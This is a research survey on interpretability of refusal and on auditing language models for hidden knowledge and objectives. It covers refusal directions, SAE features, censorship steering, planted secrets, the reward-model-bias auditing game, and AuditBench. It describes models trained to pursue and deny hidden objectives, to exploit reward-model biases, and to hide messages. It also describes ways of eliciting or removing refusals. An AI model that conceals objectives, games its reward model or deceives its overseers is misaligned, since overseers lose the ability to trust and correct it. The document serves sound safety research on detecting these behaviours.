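Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show what such a direction contains. In Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, two SAE features are enough to rebuild a refusal direction, and one of them is most active on apologies. On 100 test prompts, the rebuilt direction worked at least as well as the original. The features of a sycophancy vector from the same model had vaguer meanings and a weaker effect, and no small set of features reproduced sycophancy steering in Gemma models. These decompositions can also mislead, because an SAE learns from activations, whereas a steering vector is a difference between activations.

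Some features in a direction may not affect the output. In another small model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a set of features characteristic of refusals, but only one of them had a causal effect. That feature promotes the opening word "As", presumably the start of "As an AI". The same search found no feature that marks made-up answers, only features for topics and phrasing.

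In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made separate vectors for eleven sets of requests that models decline. Some requests concerned hate speech or crime, while others lacked necessary information or assumed that the model had a body. Cosine similarities between the vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

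Adding any of the eleven vectors nevertheless had a similar effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the refusals varied. The vector for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, and the vector for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The steering in the main results was strong enough that the models usually refused nearly everything, which left little room for the vectors to differ, but weaker steering showed a similar trade-off.

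Removing a direction revealed differences that did not appear when one was added. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

The SAE features account for both results. Joad and colleagues found a small set of features that recur across the kinds of refusal, and many others that are each specific to one style or subject. Each of the eleven directions combines the shared features with a different selection of the specific ones.

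*Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) used SAEs to find separate sets of features for recognising harm and for refusing in two open chat models. The harm features drove the refusal features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues also used SAEs in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, and found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, like the backup components mentioned above.

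### Tracing one refusal in Haiku

None of this explains how a request activates the refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues traced that step in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either one alone but refuses to advertise both together, so it has to infer the danger from the pair.

In the attribution graph, features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. These activate "harmful request" features, which activate features for assistant refusals. The refusal features then activate features that promote "I", the first word of Haiku's standard apology. Features for the chat format also contribute.

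The graph also shows the assistant and refusal features inhibiting Haiku's features for warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that post-training favoured the standard apology so strongly that it displaced a warning that would have suited the request better.

They tested this by suppressing three groups of features in turn. Suppressing the danger features weakened the later steps, and Haiku wrote the advertisement, although it eventually added a warning. Suppressing the "harmful request" features made it write something closer to a public safety announcement. Suppressing the features for the chat format replaced the apology with an immediate warning. The last result supports the claim about inhibition, since the researchers had not directly raised the warning features. The interventions set features to −2 or −3 times their normal activation, which is milder than most of those in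 the Batkin experiments but still outside the range the features can reach naturally.

To look beyond one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues examined average connections between features and computed graphs for 200 harmful requests. Features for particular dangers, such as blackmail or assassination, are active mainly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining. They feed into general "harmful request" features, which are active mainly in chats. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore propose that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that post-training connects them to a shared refusal mechanism.

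Tracing can also fail to find the cause. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined Haiku's refusal of a request about making a bomb, with the letters of "bomb" spaced apart. They expected bomb-making features to drive the refusal, as in the plainly worded request, but found none in the graph. When they changed "make" to "detect", Haiku still refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to build a bomb. This confirmed that bomb-making features were not the cause. The graph did not show what was, because the paths traced back from the earliest "harmful request" features mostly ended in error nodes.

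### One mechanism at three levels?

"One direction", "many features" and "a circuit" are mostly compatible descriptions. The direction is the overall difference between activations that precede a refusal and those that precede an ordinary answer. SAE features are candidate parts of that difference, and a circuit is an account of what activates the features and how they affect the output. Joad and colleagues describe directions and features as two levels of the same phenomenon. The interchangeable circuits that Cheng and colleagues found would explain how such different vectors can have such similar effects.

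These findings conflict if "one direction" means that every refusal depends on the same direction and on nothing else. The refusals that survived removal of the safety direction count against this reading, as do the several dozen influential features in Haiku, which fall into several loose groups. The fit between all three levels is still an inference, because the SAE results, patching results and attribution graphs come mostly from different models.

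Researchers disagree more sharply about attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each. It answered all of them correctly. When a statement that the user meant to do harm came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

The model still represented the right answer. In about 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But the attention heads that normally retrieve the answer no longer attended to it reliably. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a "refuse and redirect" feature, which combines with features for harmful content to lower the heads' attention weights. Suppressing this feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the computation that determines where certain heads attend.

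This effect runs through QK, the route that hardly mattered in the steering experiments. Both results can be true, because Cheng and colleagues studied the effect of adding a vector at every position, whereas Goel and colleagues, who present their work as preliminary, studied how a model withholds an answer without steering. They also used different models and tasks. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a steering vector works through the same path as the behaviour it imitates. An attribution graph with frozen attention weights would have omitted the crucial step in the unsteered case.

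### Political questions and skipped reasoning

Some models also withhold answers for political reasons. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, began with ordinary refusals in eight open chat models. They sampled the first few tokens of possible answers and gave each prompt a score:

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

Here p is the probability of the opening s, and f is 1 if s refuses, −1 if it complies and 0 if it is unclear. If a model refuses with probability 0.7, complies with probability 0.2 and is otherwise unclear, the score is 0.5. The researchers averaged the activations for refused prompts, weighting each by its score, and did the same for prompts the model complied with. They subtracted the average for unclear prompts from both and took the difference between the resulting directions as the steering vector. Steering along this vector raised or lowered the probability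 of refusal, and an activation's position along it correlated with the refusal score.

These vectors came from harmful and harmless instructions. To study political censorship, Cyberey and Evans used three smaller models distilled from (trained on the outputs of) DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompts included 1,455 that other researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to object to. On many of these, the models closed the reasoning section immediately after opening it, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression".

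| Model size (parameters) | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.95% | 59.79% | 24.81% |
| 7 billion | 32.44% | 75.26% | 31.48% |
| 32 billion | 43.57% | 74.78% | 41.58% |

The models skipped their reasoning on about 5% of harmful prompts or fewer, so the behavior is largely specific to political subjects. They skipped it in nearly every political refusal, but they also skipped it on 33% to 44% of political prompts, depending on the model, without using a refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers, which a count of refusals alone would miss, often followed the government's position.

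The researchers made a second vector for skipping the reasoning. In these models, two line breaks after the marker that opens the reasoning signal that the reasoning will end at once, and a single line break signals that it will continue. They scored each prompt by subtracting the probability of a single line break from the probability of two, and otherwise used the same method. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering against this vector made the model reason, and steering with it made the model stop reasoning.

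Skipped reasoning may not cause the refusals. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) also found skipped reasoning and refusals together in a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. But when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 queries. An earlier step that recognises a sensitive subject could produce both the skipped reasoning and the refusals. If so, the vector for skipped reasoning might partly represent that recognition, since political prompts lie furthest along it. Steering against the vector could then do more than restore the reasoning.

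Cyberey and Evans conclude from examples that the model has knowledge of subjects it had refused to discuss. After steering, for example, it listed reasons why the 1989 Tiananmen Square events are taboo in China, including political suppression and government censorship. This answer is hard to explain unless the model had learned something about the subject.

The Taiwan example is weaker evidence. Without steering, the model skipped its reasoning and upheld the One-China principle, the position that Taiwan is part of China. With moderate steering, it reasoned and called the matter complex. At three times that strength, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. If steering only uncovered a view the model already held, it would be hard to say which answer expressed that view. The strength of the steering seems to have determined the model's position as well as whether it discussed the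 question.

Cyberey and Evans did not score the political answers for accuracy, so their evaluation doesn't show how much of the recovered material is true. They scored refusal and, for harmful requests, how harmful the answers were, as a stand-in for usefulness. *Refusal Steering* (2025) extends the approach to political refusals in a much larger Chinese model, but a lower refusal rate there would not show that the answers are true either. A fairer test would mix factual questions that have documented answers with questions about political events that never happened. If steering made the model describe the invented events just as fluently, its fluency about the real ones would be poor evidence of knowledge.

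## Facts that a model was trained to deny knowing

Steered answers about censored politics are hard to judge because nobody has a record of what the model knew beforehand. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by fine-tuning open models (training them further on a narrow set of examples) to use a chosen fact while denying knowledge of it. They then compared methods for extracting the fact.

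### Three planted secrets

The first kind of model plays the word game Taboo. It has a secret word, gives hints about it and never says it. Cywiński and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations containing hints and 150 examples in which the assistant refuses a demand to reveal the word. The word appears nowhere in the training data or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The team made three of these models, with the secret words "gold", "moon" and "cloud".

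The second model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives its secret in the prompt, as an instruction placed next to an ordinary question. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. One such instruction decodes to "deliver your message as a telegram", and the model answers a question about smartphones with "STOP" between its sentences. The model learned to obey these instructions from about 43,000 examples and learned not to reveal them from another 5,000.

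The third model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, has two versions, one that answers as if the user is female and one that answers as if the user is male. When a user asks how much iron they need, the female version gives 18 mg a day, the figure for most women under 50, and the male version gives 8 mg. If the user asks directly what their gender is, both versions say they can't determine it.

Before looking for the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues checked that their models used them. On 400 two-choice questions whose answers depend on the user's gender, the fine-tuned models scored far above the original model and about as well as the original did when its prompt stated the gender. The fine-tuned models therefore act on the fact they deny knowing, although the denial itself could still be a learned reflex. By contrast, *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveyed seven families of trained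 model organisms and found only limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they deny.

### What the auditor sees

A second language model, the auditor, has to guess the secret. It is smaller than the model it investigates, to imitate people overseeing a system more capable than their tools. For the encoded instructions, the researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor because it can't decode Base64.

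In each trial, the auditor sees one question, one answer and the output of one method. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, of which only the closest counts. It is also told what kind of secret to look for. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses the same three kinds of secret to test a model trained to explain activations. It gives similar help, since one of its questions allows only "Male" or "Female" as an answer. A method could do well in these tests and still be of little use to someone with no idea what a model was hiding.

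For the SAEs, Cywiński and colleagues took activations from one middle layer, at tokens where they expected to find the secret. These were the markers that open the assistant's turn in Taboo, words such as "my" in the user's question for gender, and the coded string itself for the instruction. Many features are active at any token, and most have nothing to do with a secret, so the researchers ranked them:

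score(f) = (mean activation of f) × log(1/d)

The mean is over the chosen tokens, and d is the feature's density, the share of tokens in a large body of text that activate it. The formula is adapted from a search-engine method that gives more weight to words common in one document and rare elsewhere.

In an invented example, a feature for gold has activations of 6 and 4 on two chosen tokens and is active on one token in 1,000 generally. Its score is its mean activation, 5, times the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, which gives 34.5. A punctuation feature with a mean of 18 is active on half of all tokens, so its score is 18 times the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which gives 12.5. The gold feature ranks higher even though its mean activation is less than a third as large.

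The auditor receives either the labels of the top features or the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings are most similar to each feature's direction. With the logit lens, it receives the most probable tokens at the same layer.

In one Taboo trial, the user wrote only "Clue me in." The logit lens ranked "gold" first, followed by several forms of "sorry". The top two SAE features had labels about artificial intelligence and programming, and the third had a label about valuable materials, particularly gold. The researchers read tokens that come before the model's hint, so neither result could have come from the hint's wording.

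### Questions that need the secret and questions that don't

The researchers used two sets of questions. The ordinary ones ask for a hint, advice on posture or a description of a sunset, and the direct ones are meant to make the model reveal what it was trained to deny knowing.

On ordinary questions, both the logit lens and the SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers applied the same methods to the original, untuned models. This mostly did not help, and irrelevant words sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was the encoded instruction, because the original Llama model can already decode some Base64. The useful signal therefore came mainly from the fine-tuning.

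Lists of tokens helped more than feature labels, probably because the secrets are specific words and the labels are broader. But the lists could also be misleading, and for the gender models they included words for both genders. One variant, which compares activations directly with the embeddings of vocabulary tokens, often ranked female words above male ones in the male model. For the encoded instruction, the SAE gave cleaner results than this variant but missed any word its dictionary had no feature for.

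On direct questions, reading the activations still helped in all three settings, but prefilling did better in two of them. To prefill an answer, the researcher writes its opening, such as "The gender I've concluded for you is:", and lets the model continue. A related method has the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and on the encoded instruction, and neither needs access to the network's internals. In preliminary tests on gender, ten different openings gave success rates from 44.6% to 88%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

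Prefilling mostly failed on Taboo. The model completed the sentence with a wrong word, often "secret". Asking for the word in another language also failed on its own, but the success rate rose sharply when the researchers combined the two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning had suppressed the English token for "gold" but not its translations. If so, the English word is still present in the model but outweighed, which would explain why it can rank first in a middle layer and never appear in the answer.

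Reading the secret from the model's activations often failed on direct questions because the model could refuse without using the secret. It can decline to answer "What is my gender?" just by recognising the kind of question, without representing the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues say that the secret was represented in only a fraction of these answers. In the rest, an SAE or the logit lens had nothing to find, although the model would have used the same fact to answer a question about iron.

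A reader of the study suggested asking indirect questions whose answers depend on the secret, such as what to wear to a wedding or which word is unrelated to the secret word. The researchers expected this to work but said their ordinary questions already did much the same. They also considered asking for an unrelated word first and the secret second, but thought this would give reading an unfair advantage. That objection is reasonable when comparing methods, but an auditor who only wants the secret has no reason to avoid such questions.

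An earlier study of Taboo models also suggests that it helps to have the model use its secret first. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models, each with a different secret word.

| Method | Models whose word it found at least once in ten attempts | Correct attempts overall |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions | 17.5% | 2.4% |
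| Prefilled answer, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilled answer, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, top five features | 55% | 35% |

Three turns of play raised the success rate of prefilling from 2% to 57.5%, perhaps because the model had been using the secret word to produce hints. The top-five results look better partly because they allow up to 50 guesses per model instead of ten. The secrets were also not very well hidden, since another model could usually work out the word from the hints alone.

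### Random noise as crude steering

Cywiński and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the activations at one layer of their three kinds of model:

h ← h + ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers with an average of zero, and the researcher chooses how large they typically are. This is a crude form of steering that moves the activations without aiming at any concept, so the researcher doesn't need to guess the secret first. The researcher hopes the noise will disrupt the concealment before it disrupts the knowledge.

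Noise by itself barely helped the auditor. The small gains came mainly from less coherent text, which sometimes contained clues such as gender-specific emojis. At other times the model ignored the demand to confess and gave a hint or followed the hidden instruction. Choosing each word more randomly, without changing the activations, had a similarly small effect. The gains are therefore poor evidence that noise disabled anything specific to concealment.

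The researchers describe noise combined with prefilling as highly effective on Taboo, but in their results for ten openings, the best one rose only from 0% to 2%. In the other two settings, noise made prefilling less effective.

### Traces left by narrow training

White-box methods, which read the network's internals, beat prefilling only in the Taboo setting. Cywiński and colleagues caution that each of their secrets comes from a single round of fine-tuning. Secrets that arise more organically may be spread more widely through a network, which would make them harder for these methods to find.

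Narrow fine-tuning can make a secret easy to read in a quite general way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models, including six Taboo models, with the versions from before that training. They ran each pair on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

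δ = mean(h after fine-tuning − h before)

They converted δ into words with the logit lens and a related method. With the better of the two, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model. They also used δ as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests. One model had been fine-tuned on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

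This kind of steering requires no guess about the secret, because the vector comes from comparing two models. However, it requires access to the model from before fine-tuning, and it reveals what the fine-tuning was about rather than what the model conceals. An AI agent with these results identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, in up to 50 exchanges. Chatting did work well on the Taboo models, because they openly say that they are playing the game.

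These traces weaken the control with the untuned models. The control showed that the signal came from fine-tuning, but a trace present in every text would pass the same test even if the model didn't use it to answer the question. Such a trace may also partly explain why reading worked best on Taboo, even when the model refused.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Since every training example concerns the same subject, the model does well by representing that subject constantly. In models trained on false facts, adding a tenth as much unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the training. The models also learned the false facts less well, which was especially clear in a small Llama model.

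Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so a secret that a model acquired during its main training could be much harder to read than these planted ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that are already censored instead of planting secrets in them.

### Steering towards honesty

Cywiński and colleagues name truthfulness steering as a promising method that they did not test. It would need contrastive pairs of honest and dishonest answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes making such pairs by having a language model rewrite deceptive answers so that they admit any deceptive instructions.

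Other researchers have since tried honesty steering on different models, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared steering and SAEs on 56 models with other hidden behaviours. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), honesty vectors raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. Two of the three methods steer only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a learned boundary, as *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* explains. The test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states in other circumstances, whereas Cywiński and colleagues trained theirs to deny the fact whenever a user asks for it.

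Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, came closer to that situation. They had a model play deceptive and honest characters, took the difference between its average activations in the two roles, and steered along that direction in 27 scenarios involving a hidden fact. Without steering, the model disclosed the fact 48% of the time. Steering towards honesty raised this to 61%, an increase that could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 26 points. Steering towards deception lowered it to 20%, while steering along two random directions left it between 43% and 52%. Steering clearly made the model more secretive, but the evidence that it also made the model more open is weak. A single AI reader judged the answers, and each scenario had only one answer per condition.

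Al Zami and colleagues also steered a separate model that knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. This time they got the steering direction by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. Steering along this direction made the model reveal the gender more often than steering along one random direction did, at every strength they compared. But this happened whether they added or subtracted the direction, and only when an earlier message had already suggested that the user was male. They call the result "suggestive only".

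An effect in both directions is odd for a vector that is supposed to represent knowledge. The steering may have disrupted the denial, and the model may then have picked up the clue in the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues' gender models would allow a cleaner test, because they come in a male and a female version and the questions need not contain a clue. A vector that only pushed the model to name one gender would give the right answer for only one version.

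## A concealed objective in a model given to auditors

In the experiments with planted facts, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a harder task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to pursue an unwanted objective without revealing it, then asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model for concerning behaviour and its causes.

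An objective is harder to identify than a fact because different objectives can produce the same answer. A model might add chocolate to a soup recipe because its training rewarded chocolate, or because its objective is to get high scores from whatever grades its answers.

### Training a model to please its scorer

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict how people would rate answers. The assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so it can raise its score by exploiting any systematic errors the reward model makes. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would dislike it.

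Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors, or biases, and attributed them to a fictional Oxford study. For example, reward models supposedly score recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalise advice to see a doctor. They continued the pretraining of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 machine-written documents written as if the study were real. Next they fine-tuned the model on answers that exploit 47 of the biases, then trained it with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had the same 47.

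They held back the other five biases as a test. A model that had only learned 47 habits should not have exploited these five, but the trained model did so in 45% of the answers where they applied, compared with 17% for the original Haiku and 20% for a model given the same fine-tuning without the documents. The trained model also tended to exploit new biases described in a news article in its prompt, and it did so more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to groups such as mathematicians. Marks and colleagues call this an objective, which they define as behaviour that stays consistent with a goal in situations the training did not cover. Their definition doesn't require the network to represent the goal internally.

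At first, when asked why it named Python variables in an unusual style, the model mentioned the biases in 23% of its answers. During reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore included prompts designed to extract a confession, and penalised confessions heavily. On new prompts of this kind, the share of answers that discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3%.

### Four teams

Three teams received the model's weights and much of its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. About one in 10,000 of these sequences came from the documents on the fictional biases. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

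To win, a team had to list more than 90% of the biases and explain one odd behaviour, which was ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. This behaviour was one of the five held-back biases, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples that would reveal it. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the biases.

| Team | Access | Time until discovery | Total hours of work |
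|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Never (over 14 hours) | Over 70 |

Team 1's time probably makes SAEs look faster than they are. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organisers split because one member in New York had found the documents before most of the Californian members were awake. Team 1 was therefore one person, who was either lucky or skilful. Team 2, the rest of the group, had the same tools but was slower than the team without SAEs. An earlier tester with the same access failed to solve a prototype of the game in nine hours.

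Team 3 had the weights but in practice used only the model's answers. It prefilled the start of a private planning note, up to the point where the model would list what it should not mention. Among hundreds of samples, the team found references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was preparing to search the data for those terms when it found the documents another way, through a made-up name, Carlos Mendoza, that appeared both in one of them and in a reinforcement learning example.

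Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's biased behaviours and never found their cause. It could have done so in principle, because the model will describe the Oxford study and its findings to anyone who asks about it by name. But without the data, the team couldn't rule out that training had rewarded each behaviour separately. Team 3 succeeded without looking inside the network, which suggests that lacking the data hurt Team 4 more than lacking the weights did, although the teams also had different members.

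### From odd answers to the documents

Team 2 took the longer SAE route, which started from suspicious answers:

1. The team chatted with the model and noted strange behaviour, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers.
2. It found an SAE feature that was active where the model abruptly changed the subject in this way.
3. It examined features whose directions were close to that one. One of them responded to text in angle brackets, and the training texts that activated it included private planning notes that the organisers had failed to delete from 44 of about 70,000 fine-tuning examples.
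4. It prefilled answers with the opening of such a note, which brought out more odd behaviour.
5. It put the behaviours into one prompt and ranked the features active on it. The eighth was most active on training documents about the biases of reward models.

These documents explained the quirks. The teams that found them completed their lists by searching the data and asking the model about reward-model biases.

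Team 1's researcher started from the wording of the game's instructions rather than from the odd answers. The prompt was "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." He looked at the features active on the final full stop and checked almost 200 before finding one for reward-model biases. He would have found it much sooner by looking at the features active on the word "behaviors".

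Both SAE routes depended on the training data in two ways. The teams had trained their SAEs on text that included the documents, so the SAEs could learn a feature for the biases. The teams then used the same documents to work out what the feature meant. As with the planted facts, an objective that arose more naturally could be harder to find, here because there might be no document that describes it.

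### What a text search could find

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested simpler methods, already knowing the answer. One of these, semantic search, uses a small separate network to convert a query and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. A document about the biases came 20th when the query was Team 1's prompt, and one came first when it was Team 2's list of behaviours.

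The search didn't use the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything the model was hiding. The researchers had first interpreted Team 1's result as SAEs uncovering hidden knowledge, but they now had to allow that the feature had responded to a prompt about AI behaviour only because the documents were also about AI behaviour.

Better evidence came from prompts that showed a bias without describing it. In one, the model answers a question about wedding rings and adds the atomic number of gold. Semantic search with such examples usually failed, but in all six reported examples, SAE features for the biases were among the 62 most active out of a million. Surface similarity also can't easily explain why two of these features were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary chats, where neither the user nor the model had mentioned reward models.

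This follow-up gave the SAEs some advantages the teams lacked. The researchers had found that an SAE trained only on the pretraining text learned better features for the biases, so they used one. They also thought of checking the assistant's marker only after noticing a bias feature there. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle help with such audits, but that they would need more blind trials to know whether it does in practice.

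### What steering added

Steering did not lead any of the three winning teams to the documents. In the follow-up, it served as a way of choosing which features to inspect. Let f₀ be a feature's natural activation on a prompt, and C the part of the answer that shows the bias. The steering effect is

E = log p(C, with f = (1 + α)f₀) − log p(C, with f = (1 − α)f₀)

With α = 4, the researchers compare the probability of C at five times the feature's natural activation with its probability at −3 times that activation. For example, if "chocolate" had a probability of 40% in the first case and 10% in the second, E would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. This test can't find inhibited features, because their activation is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

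The table shows the position of the highest-ranked bias feature under each method. A low number means that an auditor would reach it sooner.

| Biased answer | Rank by activation | Rank by size of steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments the user in Chinese (held back) | 27 | 3 |
| Puts chocolate in an omelette | 18 | 5 |
| Adds a verse about the poem (held back) | 51 | 8 |
| Uses exclamation marks in Portuguese | 40 | 16 |
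| Uses colour words in Spanish (held back) | 62 | 30 |
| Gives the atomic number of gold | 18 | 63 |

Steering gives the better rank in five of the six cases. But Marks and colleagues had already seen what worked when they chose the high value of α and decided to ignore the sign of E. They had to ignore the sign because raising a bias feature sometimes made the biased text less likely, which they could not explain. An auditor would also need an example of the behaviour to start from.

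Other kinds of steering did worse. The model revealed its objective in fewer than 1% of answers when the researchers added random noise to its activations. Steering with features related to honesty didn't help either, though they tried this only briefly. The secrecy training had covered only what the model says as an assistant, and when the researchers had it continue a plain text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% of the continuations attributed those habits to the biases.

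### How the objective reaches an answer

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how the same model acts on its objective. They already knew the objective when they began, because Jack Lindsey had found the documents for Team 1. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on pretraining text that included the fictional documents but no chats.

One feature was active in that text almost only where a document discussed the Oxford study or its biases. But it was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the chat format and kept the same questions, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Five related features followed the same pattern, though one was active in just 19% of the chats. Lindsey and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character.

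They then traced three biased answers. In each graph, the bias features combine with features for the subject of the conversation.

The first answer is a one-line poem followed by a verse about writing it. Features for the chat format and for AI activate the bias features. The bias features and poetry features together activate features for adding something to a finished text, which make the opening "And now" more likely. Inhibiting the bias features cut the probability of such an ending from about 48% to about 12%.

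In the second example, a user asks about top law schools, and the model adds a reminder to call the emergency number 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. The bias features combine with features for law. Of 50 samples, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged the user to vote, another of the biases. With the bias features inhibited, these shares fell to 6% and 0%. The 9-1-1 result is especially informative because the reminder, like the extra verse, was one of the five held-back biases.

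The third answer names chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. The bias features contribute only weakly to this answer, while features for ordinary cooking, such as those for herbs, promote "chocolate" directly and more strongly. Training had rewarded this behaviour and seems to have made it largely independent of the objective. Even so, steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", a sensible reply that suggests the intervention had not simply broken the model.

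An auditor with only the SAE could have learned that a bias feature was active in the soup conversation, but not that most of the push towards chocolate came from elsewhere. The researchers could use the graphs to separate the two routes because they already knew which features and answers to examine. The auditors in the game knew neither, and two of the teams used the SAE to find the documents. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with their current methods could easily miss an important computation, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

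All three graphs explain biased behaviour rather than a denial, so they don't show how the model keeps its objective out of its answers when someone asks about it.

### Audits without the documents or the human teams

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE's training data needs to include the fictional documents. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same kind of objective and trained it to hide the objective more successfully than Haiku did. Having the model continue plain text about the assistant had exposed the objective in Haiku, but almost never did in Llama.

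The researchers used an SAE that others had trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 features most active on the assistant's marker, one was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population or recommending a film. This feature was also active on the fictional documents. In the original model, however, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes to machine learning. An auditor without the documents could have noticed that one feature linked many odd habits, but its usual label would have done little to explain why. The researchers are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

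The game is also hard to repeat with human auditors, because those who know the answer can't play again. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with a language model that could chat with the Haiku model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used those tools and found signs that the Haiku model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions.

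The agent won the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Two other agents worked on different models. One wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of its runs, the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held many probing conversations and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but left people a large number of transcripts to review.

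The 42% may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent. A single planted objective is also a narrow test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later widened it to 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

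## Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A method that uncovers one planted objective may work well in general, or it may just suit that objective. AuditBench makes it easier to tell which by testing steering, SAEs and several other tools on each of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built the models from Llama 3.3 70B, gave each model one of 14 behaviours and trained it not to admit this. A language model acts as the auditor, so the researchers can repeat each audit many times.

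### Training a behaviour and its denial

All the models answer as PRISM-4, a fictional assistant. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is hiding messages about AI welfare in text that the model believes is synthetic training data.

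The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. They trained the "transcript" models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the "document" models on 40,000 machine-written documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

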